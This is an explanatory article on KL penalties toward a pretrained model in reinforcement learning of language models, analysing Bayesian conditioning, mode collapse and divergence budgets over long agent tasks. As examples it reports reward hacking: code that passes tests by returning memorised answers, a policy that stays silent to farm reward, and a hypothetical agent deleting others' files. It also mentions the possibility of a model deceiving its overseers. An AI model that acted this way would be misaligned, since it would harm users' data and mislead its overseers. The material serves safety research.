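# KL Regularization Toward the Pretrained Model as a Way of Preserving Human-Derived Priors

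## The KL penalty and what it is meant to preserve

KL regularization limits how far a language model changes while reinforcement learning trains it to earn reward. Developers keep a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model and compare the probabilities that the two models give to each output of the model in training. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the frozen copy would rarely have produced that output. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the frozen copy learned its probabilities from text that people wrote, the penalty also keeps the trained model closer to human writing and perhaps, through the writing, to human habits of conduct. It is much less clear that this works when training is long and only results earn reward.

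### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model that has had this training but no training on reward is called a pretrained model. Its probabilities reflect what people tend to write in a given context, such as the middle of a love story or a system administrator's terminal log. These probabilities are its human-derived prior over behaviour.

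A pretrained model continues text, but does not necessarily do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe that most later work started from, which turned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The difference between two responses' numbers represents the log odds that a person prefers one to the other, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time.

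In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy because it gives each possible next token or action a probability. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to reward, and in InstructGPT's training it was a single prompt and a single response.

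Outcome-based training keeps this loop but replaces the reward model with a verification function, as Lambert describes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from his course on post-training. The function is a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Episodes can now be long, since an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line) may take dozens of steps before receiving any reward.

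The designers want good answers or working software (the true reward), but training maximises the score that either kind of judge gives (the proxy reward). A policy is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

### Two plans for a full disk

Suppose someone tells an agent to free space on a crowded server, and training rewards it for each gigabyte freed. The agent could carefully find and delete the temporary files it created itself, or it could carelessly delete a large shared folder that nobody mentioned and where other people keep their work. The careless plan gets more reward because it frees more space, and the reward includes no penalty for deleting other people's files.

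Suppose also, with a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, that the reference model (the frozen copy) would pick the careful plan 99 times in 100. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × ln[ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

with the sum running over the possible outputs y. In words, it is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log of how much more probable each output is under the policy than under the reference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an output e times (about 2.7 times) less likely under the reference costs one nat more.

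If training moves the policy to even odds between the two plans, the careful plan contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or −0.34, to the divergence, and the careless one contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.96. The total is 1.61 nats. A policy that always deletes the folder has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. A policy that never deletes it has also moved away from the reference, which deletes it one time in a hundred, but its divergence is only 0.01 nats.

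The order of the two distributions matters. KL(policy ‖ reference) averages over the policy's outputs, while KL(reference ‖ policy) averages over the reference's and comes to 0.64 nats for the even-odds policy. If the careless plan were ten thousand times rarer under the reference, at one case in a million, KL(policy ‖ reference) would rise from 1.61 to 6.21 nats, but KL(reference ‖ policy) would rise only from 0.64 to 0.69. An output that the policy has adopted but the reference almost never produces therefore adds a lot to the first divergence and very little to the second. According to Lambert, the first is estimated in practice by sampling text from the policy, scoring the same tokens with both models, and subtracting the log-probabilities.

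Training with the penalty then maximises

J(policy) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( policy(·|x) ‖ reference(·|x) )

where x is the prompt, y an output that the policy samples, r the reward and E the average. The coefficient β fixes the exchange rate. In the words of Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, it determines "how much reward is needed to justify departing" from the original model by a certain distance. At β = 0.1 the complete switch to the careless plan costs 0.46 units of reward. If the shared folder is worth a whole unit more than the temporary files, deleting it still pays. At β = 1 it does not.

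Korbak and colleagues also show that, without the penalty, the optimal policy places all its probability on the highest-reward output, or on the tied outputs if there are several. They stress that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimal policy still spreads probability across outputs, and they interpret it as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward provides the evidence.

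### Why researchers adopted it

The KL penalty was used in music generation before it was used in text generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. They trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy, and trained another copy by reinforcement learning on rules from a textbook of melodic composition, such as staying in key, resolving leaps and not repeating the same note too often. The rules were incomplete, so they used the penalty to preserve what the network had learned from real songs. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The penalised versions stayed closer to the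 frozen copy over three million training steps, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network.

The KL penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that is already likely under the reference model, and the same paper gives an early hint of this limit. In a second experiment, the network generated molecules as strings of characters and was rewarded for drug-like properties. The team had to patch the reward function after seeing that the network could collect reward by repeating the one-character molecule "N" or by writing long chains of carbon. Even then, the penalised model leaned toward simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because carbon was already highly likely under the pretrained network. Its average score on a standard index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

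*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) trained chatbots on 14,232 recorded exchanges, rewarding them for signs that the human partner was enjoying the conversation and for asking questions. Without the KL penalty, the bot asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With it, the bot kept to plausible English and became cheerful and polite. Human raters gave the penalised bots total scores of about 14 to 14.7, against 11 to 12 for the corresponding unpenalised ones. According to a footnote, the penalised bots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model but earned no better ratings for quality, so the penalty had prevented a loss of quality but the reward had not improved it.

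Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2 and gave it the form that later work adopted. They subtracted β × ln(policy/reference) from the reward for each sampled output, and gave three purposes for this term. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's outputs varied. It also keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the story-continuation tasks, it was part of the task itself, because the human judges rated only style and the team relied on the penalty for coherence.

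An appendix to the paper shows what can happen without the KL term. A model was trained with no penalty to write continuations that a sentiment classifier would label as positive reviews. Whatever the opening, it produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output, still without a reference model, also produced gibberish. The KL penalty rewards both variety and probability under the reference model, since minus the divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of its outputs under the reference. The text stayed coherent only when training also favored outputs that were probable under the reference, a model of human writing.

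Runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let β adapt. After each step, the controller computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the result. β therefore changes by at most 2% per step, rising when the KL is above the target and falling when it is below. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, over continuations of 24 tokens. Ten nats is a loose constraint compared with the disk example, where a policy that always deletes the folder has a KL of less than five nats.

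The reference model changed across these papers. In Ziegler's summarization runs, it was the pretrained GPT-2 with a lower sampling temperature; for story continuations, the team first trained it further on a corpus of books. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured the divergence from a model already fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also used a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, rather than raw GPT-3, and applied the penalty at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". The penalty therefore protected a prior learned from human text and then modified by training on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts.

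The KL penalty also did not preserve everything the model had learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To fix this, the team added another term to the objective, which raised the probability of passages from the original pretraining data. In effect, this term works in the other direction of the divergence, because it averages over human text and penalizes the policy wherever it no longer gives that text high probability.

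*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives what had by then become the standard explanation for the penalty, that an "anchor policy" stops the model from drifting into low-quality or gibberish text that the reward model rates highly. The reasons stated in these papers are to keep the output fluent and the reward model's score trustworthy. Overoptimization of a reward model is closely related to the worry about agents, but none of these papers proposed the penalty as a safeguard for things the reward leaves out, such as other people's files. This helps explain why, as Lambert reports, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty once checkable rewards made gibberish less of a threat.

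### The hope, and what it takes for granted

A newer hope for the KL penalty is that it will preserve priors learned from human writing. Human writing about servers is full of people who check before they delete, ask who owns a directory, and complain about colleagues who did neither. A model pretrained on this writing should assign low probability to a careless plan for deleting files, even if its reward includes no rule about shared folders. If the penalty keeps the policy near that model, the low probability might survive training that rewards the policy for each gigabyte it frees. Designers would then not need to list every consequence that matters, because the prior would already account for them.

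For this to work, the prior has to be careful in fact, and the early papers give reasons to doubt that it is. Ouyang and colleagues describe pretrained GPT-3 models as having "poorly characterized behavior". On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%, so training on human feedback improved on the prior there. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 news summaries by their pretrained model and found 6 accurate. Even a prior learned wholly from human work can depart from it. For example, 63% of the notes the melody network generated belonged to an excessively repeated run, a known fault of such networks that the reinforcement learning was meant to correct.

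In the 2019 work, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was trained toward the lowest ratings while the penalty still held it to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote fluent explicit text and nothing else, however innocent the opening. The penalty did not prevent this because people do write explicit prose, so a reference model trained on their writing gives it a real probability.

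The disk example may have the same problem. The penalty depends on the probability that the reference model assigns to the careless command in the agent's actual situation, at a terminal with a full disk and an instruction to clear it. That probability could be high, because human text includes many scripts and forum answers that remove whole directories in one line. The people who wrote them had already looked inside, or owned the files, and saw no reason to write that down.

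## Theory: the penalty as Bayesian conditioning on the pretrained model

The training objective with the KL penalty has a known optimum, in which each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times an exponential function of its reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. The formula also determines how much reward is needed to overcome a low prior probability. For example, a low probability of deleting other people's files under the reference model protects those files only if the reward for deleting them is too small to overcome it.

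### Deriving the optimum

Without a penalty, training maximises the average reward, which changes at a constant rate as probability moves from one output to another. In the disk example, suppose the careful plan earns a reward of 0.5 and the careless plan, which frees more space, earns 1. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the careful plan to the careless one adds 0.005 to the average reward, so the average keeps rising until the careful plan has no probability left. Plain reward maximisation therefore collapses onto the best-scoring output, even when the runner-up scores almost as well.

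With the penalty, each further transfer costs more than the one before, because the charge on an output grows with the log of its probability under the policy relative to the reference. The policy is at its optimum when no small transfer between two outputs brings a gain. Taking the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability shows that this happens when

r(y) − β × ln[ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

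has the same value for every output y. Solving for the policy gives

posterior(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution is the reward-weighted posterior. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives it by the same route and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so there is only one optimum.

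Korbak and colleagues also prove a stronger claim, which covers policies that have not reached the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a shorter proof. Take any policy q and write out its divergence from the posterior:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E[ ln q(y) − ln reference(y) − r(y)/β + ln Z ]

The first two terms average to KL(q ‖ reference), and the third averages to the expected reward divided by β. Together, those three terms equal −J(q)/β, where J is the training objective. So

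J(q) = β × [ ln Z − KL(q ‖ posterior) ]

Z does not depend on q, so any change to the policy that raises the objective brings the policy closer to the posterior, and the objective is highest when the two are identical. Training therefore minimises the policy's divergence from the posterior, even though the penalty measures its divergence from the reference model.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

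Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the hypotheses are the possible outputs, and the reference model supplies their prior probabilities. The factor exp(r(y)/β) plays the role of the probability of the evidence, and dividing by Z does the rescaling.

Korbak and colleagues make the correspondence literal with a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is good. They give "yes" a probability of exp(r(y)), which requires rewards of zero or below. Subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this without changing the posterior. Suppose the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and at β = 1 the posterior is the distribution of texts that the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive.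 The coefficient β controls how much a unit of reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes training without a penalty as an infinite update, in which the reward counts as absolute truth, and training with a strong penalty as a modest update.

Nobody can compute the posterior directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Variational inference, a standard statistical method, instead takes a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and searches for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. Here the family is the set of distributions the language model can represent as its parameters vary, and reinforcement learning carries out the search. Since a KL divergence is never negative, J(q)/β can never exceed ln Z. At β = 1, ln Z is the log of the probability that the reference model produces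 a good output, and J(q) is what statisticians call an evidence lower bound.

This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, so training can fail either because the posterior is a bad target or because training doesn't get close to it. Korbak and colleagues note that other methods can approximate the same kind of target. To stop a model from cursing, for example, a developer can discard every draft that contains a curse and sample again, and the remaining texts keep their relative probabilities. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak moved the conditioning into pretraining by training models to imitate internet text together with scores for how well each passage fitted human preferences. This gave better alignment and more robustness to adversarial prompts than the other methods he compared.

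### The disk example in numbers

The reference model gives the careful plan a probability of 0.99 and the careless plan 0.01, so the odds of the careless plan start at 1 to 99. Conditioning multiplies those odds by exp(0.5/β), because the careless plan's reward is higher by 0.5.

| β | Factor on the odds of the careless plan | Careless share in the posterior | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
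| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 nats |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 nats |

Filtering samples from the reference model would give the same result. For the middle row, we can draw 10,000 plans, keep every careless one, and keep each careful one with probability exp(−5), or about 1 in 148. About 100 careless plans and 67 careful ones remain, so 60% are careless. This mixture is the best policy at β = 0.1. It scores 0.59 on the objective, compared with 0.54 for a policy that always deletes the folder and 0.50 for one that never does.

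The careless share rises steeply over a narrow range of β. It reaches one half at a β of about 0.11, where the penalty for a 99-to-1 disadvantage exactly offsets half a unit of reward. If the careless plan were ten thousand times rarer under the reference, at one case in a million, the even split would come at a β of about 0.036. A developer could then weaken the penalty only by a further factor of three before the policy became as likely to delete the folder as not, because the penalty grows with the log of the plan's rarity while reward enters linearly.

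The formula also implies that, when rewards are bounded, no behaviour can become more than exp(range/β) times as likely as it was under the reference, where the range is the highest possible reward minus the lowest. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is a factor of about 22,000, so a behaviour with a prior probability of one in a million stays at or below 2.2%. At β = 0.05, the cap is a factor of 485 million, which places no limit on such a behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend bounded rewards or, better still, rewards computed as the log of a human estimate of a probability, both of which exclude a fixed reward for each gigabyte an agent frees.

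### Conditioning on success

Outcome-based training usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The posterior multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. Passing outputs therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, while the total probability of failing outputs falls. Dymetman proves that as β goes to zero, the posterior approaches the reference model conditioned on success, which he calls the filtered model. If the reference is the pretrained model, the filtered model is the distribution that results from sampling the pretrained model and discarding every failure.

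In his small illustration, the reference model gives five outputs the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. The filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Training without a penalty need not produce this model, because a policy that always repeats one passing answer also earns the full reward. With even a very small penalty, the filtered model is the best of the policies that always pass, because it has the smallest divergence from the reference. That divergence equals −ln of the reference's pass rate, or 0.69 nats here.

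Dymetman also shows how little a value of β means by itself. If the reference passes a fraction A of the time, the posterior passes a fraction

A × exp(1/β) / [ 1 − A + A × exp(1/β) ]

of the time. A developer who wants a pass rate of 90% needs a β of about 0.23 when the reference passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 when it passes half the time. He suggests that developers choose a target pass rate and work out β from it, since the pass rate has the same meaning for every model.

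In this limit, the policy always passes and otherwise behaves as the pretrained model would, but relying on the human-derived prior in this way can still produce a policy that usually cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that the pretrained model solves a hard programming task honestly once in a million tries. Once in a thousand tries, it writes code that passes without solving the problem, for instance by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. A million tries then give about 1,000 cheating passes and one honest pass, so the model conditioned on success cheats 99.9% of the time.

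Changing β does not help, because every passing output gets the same factor. A stronger penalty produces fewer passes of both kinds, but the ratio of cheating to honest passes stays at a thousand to one. The penalty here is even larger for honesty than for cheating, since a policy that always solved the task honestly would have a divergence of 13.8 nats from the pretrained model, while one that always cheated would have 6.9.

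The conditioning itself is sound. Someone who hears that a weak student passed an almost impossible exam should suspect cheating for the same reason. On an easier task, which the pretrained model solves honestly one time in ten and cheats on one time in a thousand, conditioning on success gives honest solutions 99% of the time. The result depends on how likely honest solutions are relative to cheating under the prior. Honest solutions become less likely as tasks get harder, while returning a memorised answer to a known test may stay about as likely.

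Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the underlying difficulty with a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. A developer can condition a predictive model on what the camera shows, but not on whether the diamond is there, and a thief could have put a screen in front of the lens. A test suite has the same limitation, since code can pass the tests without being correct. They add that a reward for helpfulness could leave the model predicting either a very helpful AI or one pretending to be helpful, since both would score well.

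### The dispute over closeness to human text

The mathematics shows what the penalty does, but not whether staying close to human text is worth the lost reward. Researchers argued over this in the comments on a blog version of the Bayesian paper.

One commenter accepted the separation between target and approximation but thought the pretrained distribution was an arbitrary target. He argued that the best action is usually not random, so a policy that settles on a single answer has often done the right thing. A designer who wants variety can put it in the reward, for instance by asking the model to solve a problem given that its previous attempts all failed. Staying close to web text seemed to him "more of a hack" than working out what one cares about and optimising that. He thought the penalty was useful during training, though, because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes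 enough for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter argued similarly that if the task is to find the shortest path through a maze, a model that always gives that path is better than one that spreads its answers over several good paths.

A second commenter disagreed strongly. He doubted that people would ever give reliable feedback on something as complex as whether a model is telling the truth. If they cannot, staying close to existing data is an important defence against a policy that exploits bad feedback. He also wanted the trained model to remain a predictor, and the penalty lets a developer interpret the feedback as selecting one conditional of the original model.

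A defender of the Bayesian reading added that web text might already roughly match human preferences, so that training only needs to adjust the pretrained model a little. The reward model would then have to be accurate only on text that resembles web text, which is much easier than being accurate on everything. He thought a Bayesian should keep some prior rather than trust a reward model blindly.

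Jacob Hilton raised the practical objection that researchers were changing their models only a little, and that almost any method that raises reward while controlling the size of the change would then work. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already limits how far each update can move the policy, so with careful tuning a developer could drop the explicit penalty. The reply was that such limits are implicit penalties and still update a prior. That holds for a few small updates, but PPO's limit measures each update from the latest version of the policy, not from the pretrained model.

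Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution. The alternative is that it produces an agent that pursues high reward and might deceive its overseers to get it. They thought the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and said that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make it true if the Bayesian result held in practice. They suspected that stopping training at a chosen divergence works about as well as an explicit penalty, although they did not believe that the formal proof covers early stopping.

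They worried mainly that reinforcement learning might reuse machinery the pretrained model had developed for predicting people who pursue goals. Training for helpfulness might at first lead the model to predict a very helpful agent, and later remove everything except that agent's core optimisation process. They suggested a KL penalty, or alternating reward training with more pretraining, to keep the model capable of general prediction.

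The exchange most relevant to agents began with a question about models that query a search engine or talk with a person during training. Such a model has to choose actions in a world that responds, and the commenter thought it should therefore be an optimal policy rather than a model of text. The defender of the Bayesian reading largely agreed. He wrote that language training may be only scaffolding for a decision-maker, and that staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value. Closeness might have value in itself for an oracle that answers questions from human knowledge.

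The disk example weakens both positions. Writing a better reward helps only after somebody has thought of the shared folder. The prior compensates for the omission only if the careless command is rare under it and the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the reward. The Bayesian argument guarantees neither condition.

### Where training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the reference model stays fixed, that the policy can represent the posterior, and that training finds it. Some developers periodically replace the reference with a more recent copy of the policy. Each replacement turns the last posterior into the next prior, which changes how far the model can move in total. Even with a fixed reference, the formula describes only the end point of training. Korbak and colleagues note that it does not yet explain why, as others had observed, expected reward rises during training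 roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. They also concede that it offers little guidance on choosing β.

Dymetman uses a toy example to show what happens when the policy cannot represent its target. There are three tokens and sequences of length three, which makes 27 possible outputs. An output passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine outputs pass, and together they have a probability of about 35% under the reference model. The policy conditions each token only on the one before it, so its choice of the third token cannot depend directly on the first. It can still pass every time, for example by copying the previous token at each step.

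Training with a weak penalty drives the policy to that solution. At β = 0.2, three sequences (all zeros, all ones and all twos) hold 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, all zeros alone holds 97%. The filtered model puts about 49% of its probability on the six passing sequences that the policy drops. This happens because the objective gives pass rate 1/β times the weight of closeness to the reference. When β is small, a concentrated policy that passes slightly more often therefore scores higher than a varied one that resembles the filtered model. The same limited policy could have come much nearer to the filtered model. Its total variation distance from that model (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) was about 0.67 after training with a weak penalty, against about 0.37 for the closest policy found in the same family.

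Dymetman then gave the policy enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly, but training with a small β still collapsed. Early in training, the pull toward passing the filter was so strong that the policy settled on a single answer before it got near the target. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Real language models have far more memory than these toy models, and he calls his conclusion a qualitative prediction rather than a formal guarantee. Still, the optimal policy approaches the reference conditioned on success only as β goes to zero, which is where training is least likely to reach it.

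Other researchers place the fault in the target itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argue that under common settings the objective leads to a loss of diversity by construction, whatever algorithm optimises it. Their argument uses the ratio of any two outputs in the posterior, which needs no Z:

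posterior(a) / posterior(b) = [ reference(a) / reference(b) ] × exp( [r(a) − r(b)] / β )

Because the difference in reward is exponentiated, even a small difference can greatly change the probabilities when β is low. In their online summary, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) give 0.001 as an example of a low coefficient that effectively leaves a single solution. In the disk example, a β of 0.001 would leave the careful plan with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶. When two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, so a rare but correct solution stays rare relative to a common one.

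*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* contains a corollary that seems to contradict this. It states that if the reference gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, and so the policy cannot collapse. The premise and the first step are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a probability can be above zero and still be so small, such as 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶, that no one will ever see the output.

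*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the averaging of reward. The KL penalty only opposes this pressure, and developers must tune β to hold it off. The two diagnoses are compatible, since the reward pushes the policy toward one answer and β determines where it stops, but they lead to different remedies. The paper's method divides each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. In the disk example, this would give the careless plan two thirds of the probability before any penalty applies.

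GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty but raise the reward of each good but unlikely output just enough to cancel its disadvantage under the reference. The increase is β times the log of how many times rarer the output is than a good output that is common under the reference. The new target spreads probability evenly over all the good outputs and stays close to the reference where there are none. In their experiments with language models and molecule-design models, this improved diversity with no loss of quality.

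Hubinger and colleagues had treated collapse as a sign that trained models depart from the Bayesian limit, perhaps in other ways too, but they did not think it dangerous in itself. They thought it might even help, since a model that spreads its probability widely often says things no human would say. The new target spreads probability evenly by removing the pretrained model's preferences among outputs that earn the same reward, which is a problem for a prior over conduct. On the easier programming task, those preferences made honest solutions a hundred times more common than cheating ones. If "good" means only that the tests pass, the new target gives a cheating program the same probability as an honest one.

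## Theory: how much change a divergence limit allows in a long task

If everything goes right, penalised training should produce the reward-weighted posterior. A limit on the divergence gives a weaker guarantee, but it holds for every policy within the limit, regardless of the reward or how badly training went. It bounds how often the policy can do any particular thing, such as deleting the shared folder. The bound weakens as the limit grows, and a small per-token limit can add up to a very large one over a long task.

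### The price of a single act

Sort the possible outputs into those that contain the act and those that do not. The reference produces the act with probability p and the policy with probability q. Merging outputs into groups can hide differences between two distributions but never create them, so

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ]

The two sides are equal when the policy changes only how often the act happens and keeps the reference's relative probabilities within each group. Changing the policy this way makes the act more common with the least possible divergence.

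If the policy always performs the act, the right-hand side is ln(1/p), so making a one-in-a-million act certain requires 13.8 nats of divergence. But a policy can do a lot of harm without being certain to perform the act, and smaller probabilities require much less divergence. The table gives the highest probability that each limit allows.

| Limit on the divergence | Act at 1 in 100 under the reference | At 1 in a million | At 1 in a billion |
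|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

A KL limit of 0.1 nats allows a one-in-a-million act to become about 12,000 times more common, reaching a probability of about 1.2%. If the act starts out a thousand times rarer, the probability it can reach falls much less than a thousandfold, because the divergence depends on the starting probability only through a logarithm.

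The divergence in the training objective is also an average over prompts, so a policy can concentrate all of its allowed divergence on a few of them. For example, it could behave exactly like the reference on 138 of 139 tasks and, on the remaining one, always perform an act that the reference would perform one time in a million. The average divergence would still be just under 0.1 nats.

### From tokens to episodes

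A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. The log of that product is a sum, so the divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note for autoregressive models in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. For agents, Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, counts only the tokens that the policy generates. A directory listing or an error message enters the context, but its probability given the command is the same whichever model issued the command, so it cancels out of the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

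Even a small limit of 0.01 nats per token allows a total divergence of 20 nats over 2,000 tokens, enough to make certain an act that the reference performs twice in a billion episodes. Over 100,000 tokens it allows 1,000 nats. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a log-probability of about −10.8, so 1,000 nats is enough for about 92 consecutive tokens of arbitrary text, which is much longer than a command that deletes a folder.

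How much a KL penalty lets the policy change over a long task depends on whether the developer sums the penalty over the episode or averages it over the tokens. Suppose the reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. A policy identical to the reference incurs no penalty, so it scores at least 0, while any other policy scores at most 1 minus its penalty. With a summed penalty, the best policy therefore has a divergence of at most 10 nats, however long the episode. With an averaged penalty, the same reasoning gives a limit of an average of 10 nats per token, or a million nats over 100,000 tokens.

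An agent that learns a better way of working will probably differ a little from the reference model at thousands of tokens. If the divergence summed over a 100,000-token episode is limited to 10 nats, the agent can use an average of only 0.0001 nats per token. Developers of long-horizon agents therefore have a strong reason to loosen a whole-episode limit, but a looser limit also allows a few large changes.

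Cohen and colleagues tested how a policy uses such room. The reference was Mixtral, an openly available pretrained model, and the policy played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral. The reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, as scored by a classifier. They first tried a constant KL penalty per token. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They then designed the policy so that its divergence over a 256-token episode could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

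With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned a reliable reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few replies. After that, staying silent added little divergence, presumably because a transcript full of silences makes another one likely under the reference too. When the experimenters lengthened the chats and kept the same total budget, the average divergence per token fell, but the teacher did not become more like the reference. The share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. The experimenters advise developers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

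Zhang also shows that a penalty on each token and a penalty on the whole response generally have different optima. The per-token version uses a token's advantage as the reward signal, which is how much better the final result tends to be after that token than on average from the same point. Multiplying the optimal distributions for each token gives the whole-response posterior only when the accumulated rescaling factors are the same for every response. The exact results on the posterior therefore do not automatically apply to a per-token penalty.

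### A cap on each act or a limit on the average

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a different kind of limit. It takes a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, ranks the actions by expected reward, and samples from the top fraction in proportion to their original probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10% of the distribution, measured by probability, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was.

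The cap also limits the expected cost of harms that the reward leaves out. If the hidden cost of an action is never negative, multiplying every probability by at most ten multiplies the expected cost by at most ten. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives this bound and a bound of 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the guarantee assumes people's own behaviour loses little on average to whatever they left out of the reward. It also assumes that hidden benefits have an upper limit. Without that limit, a trusted distribution could look harmless on average because large benefits offset large harms, and the quantilizer might keep only the harms.

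A cap on every probability ratio also limits the average divergence, but a limit on the average divergence does not guarantee a cap on every ratio. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of exactly ln 10, or 2.3 nats, because every action it can take is ten times as likely as before. It can perform a one-in-a-million act at most ten times in a million. Another policy with the same divergence could perform that act 20% of the time by leaving everything else almost unchanged.

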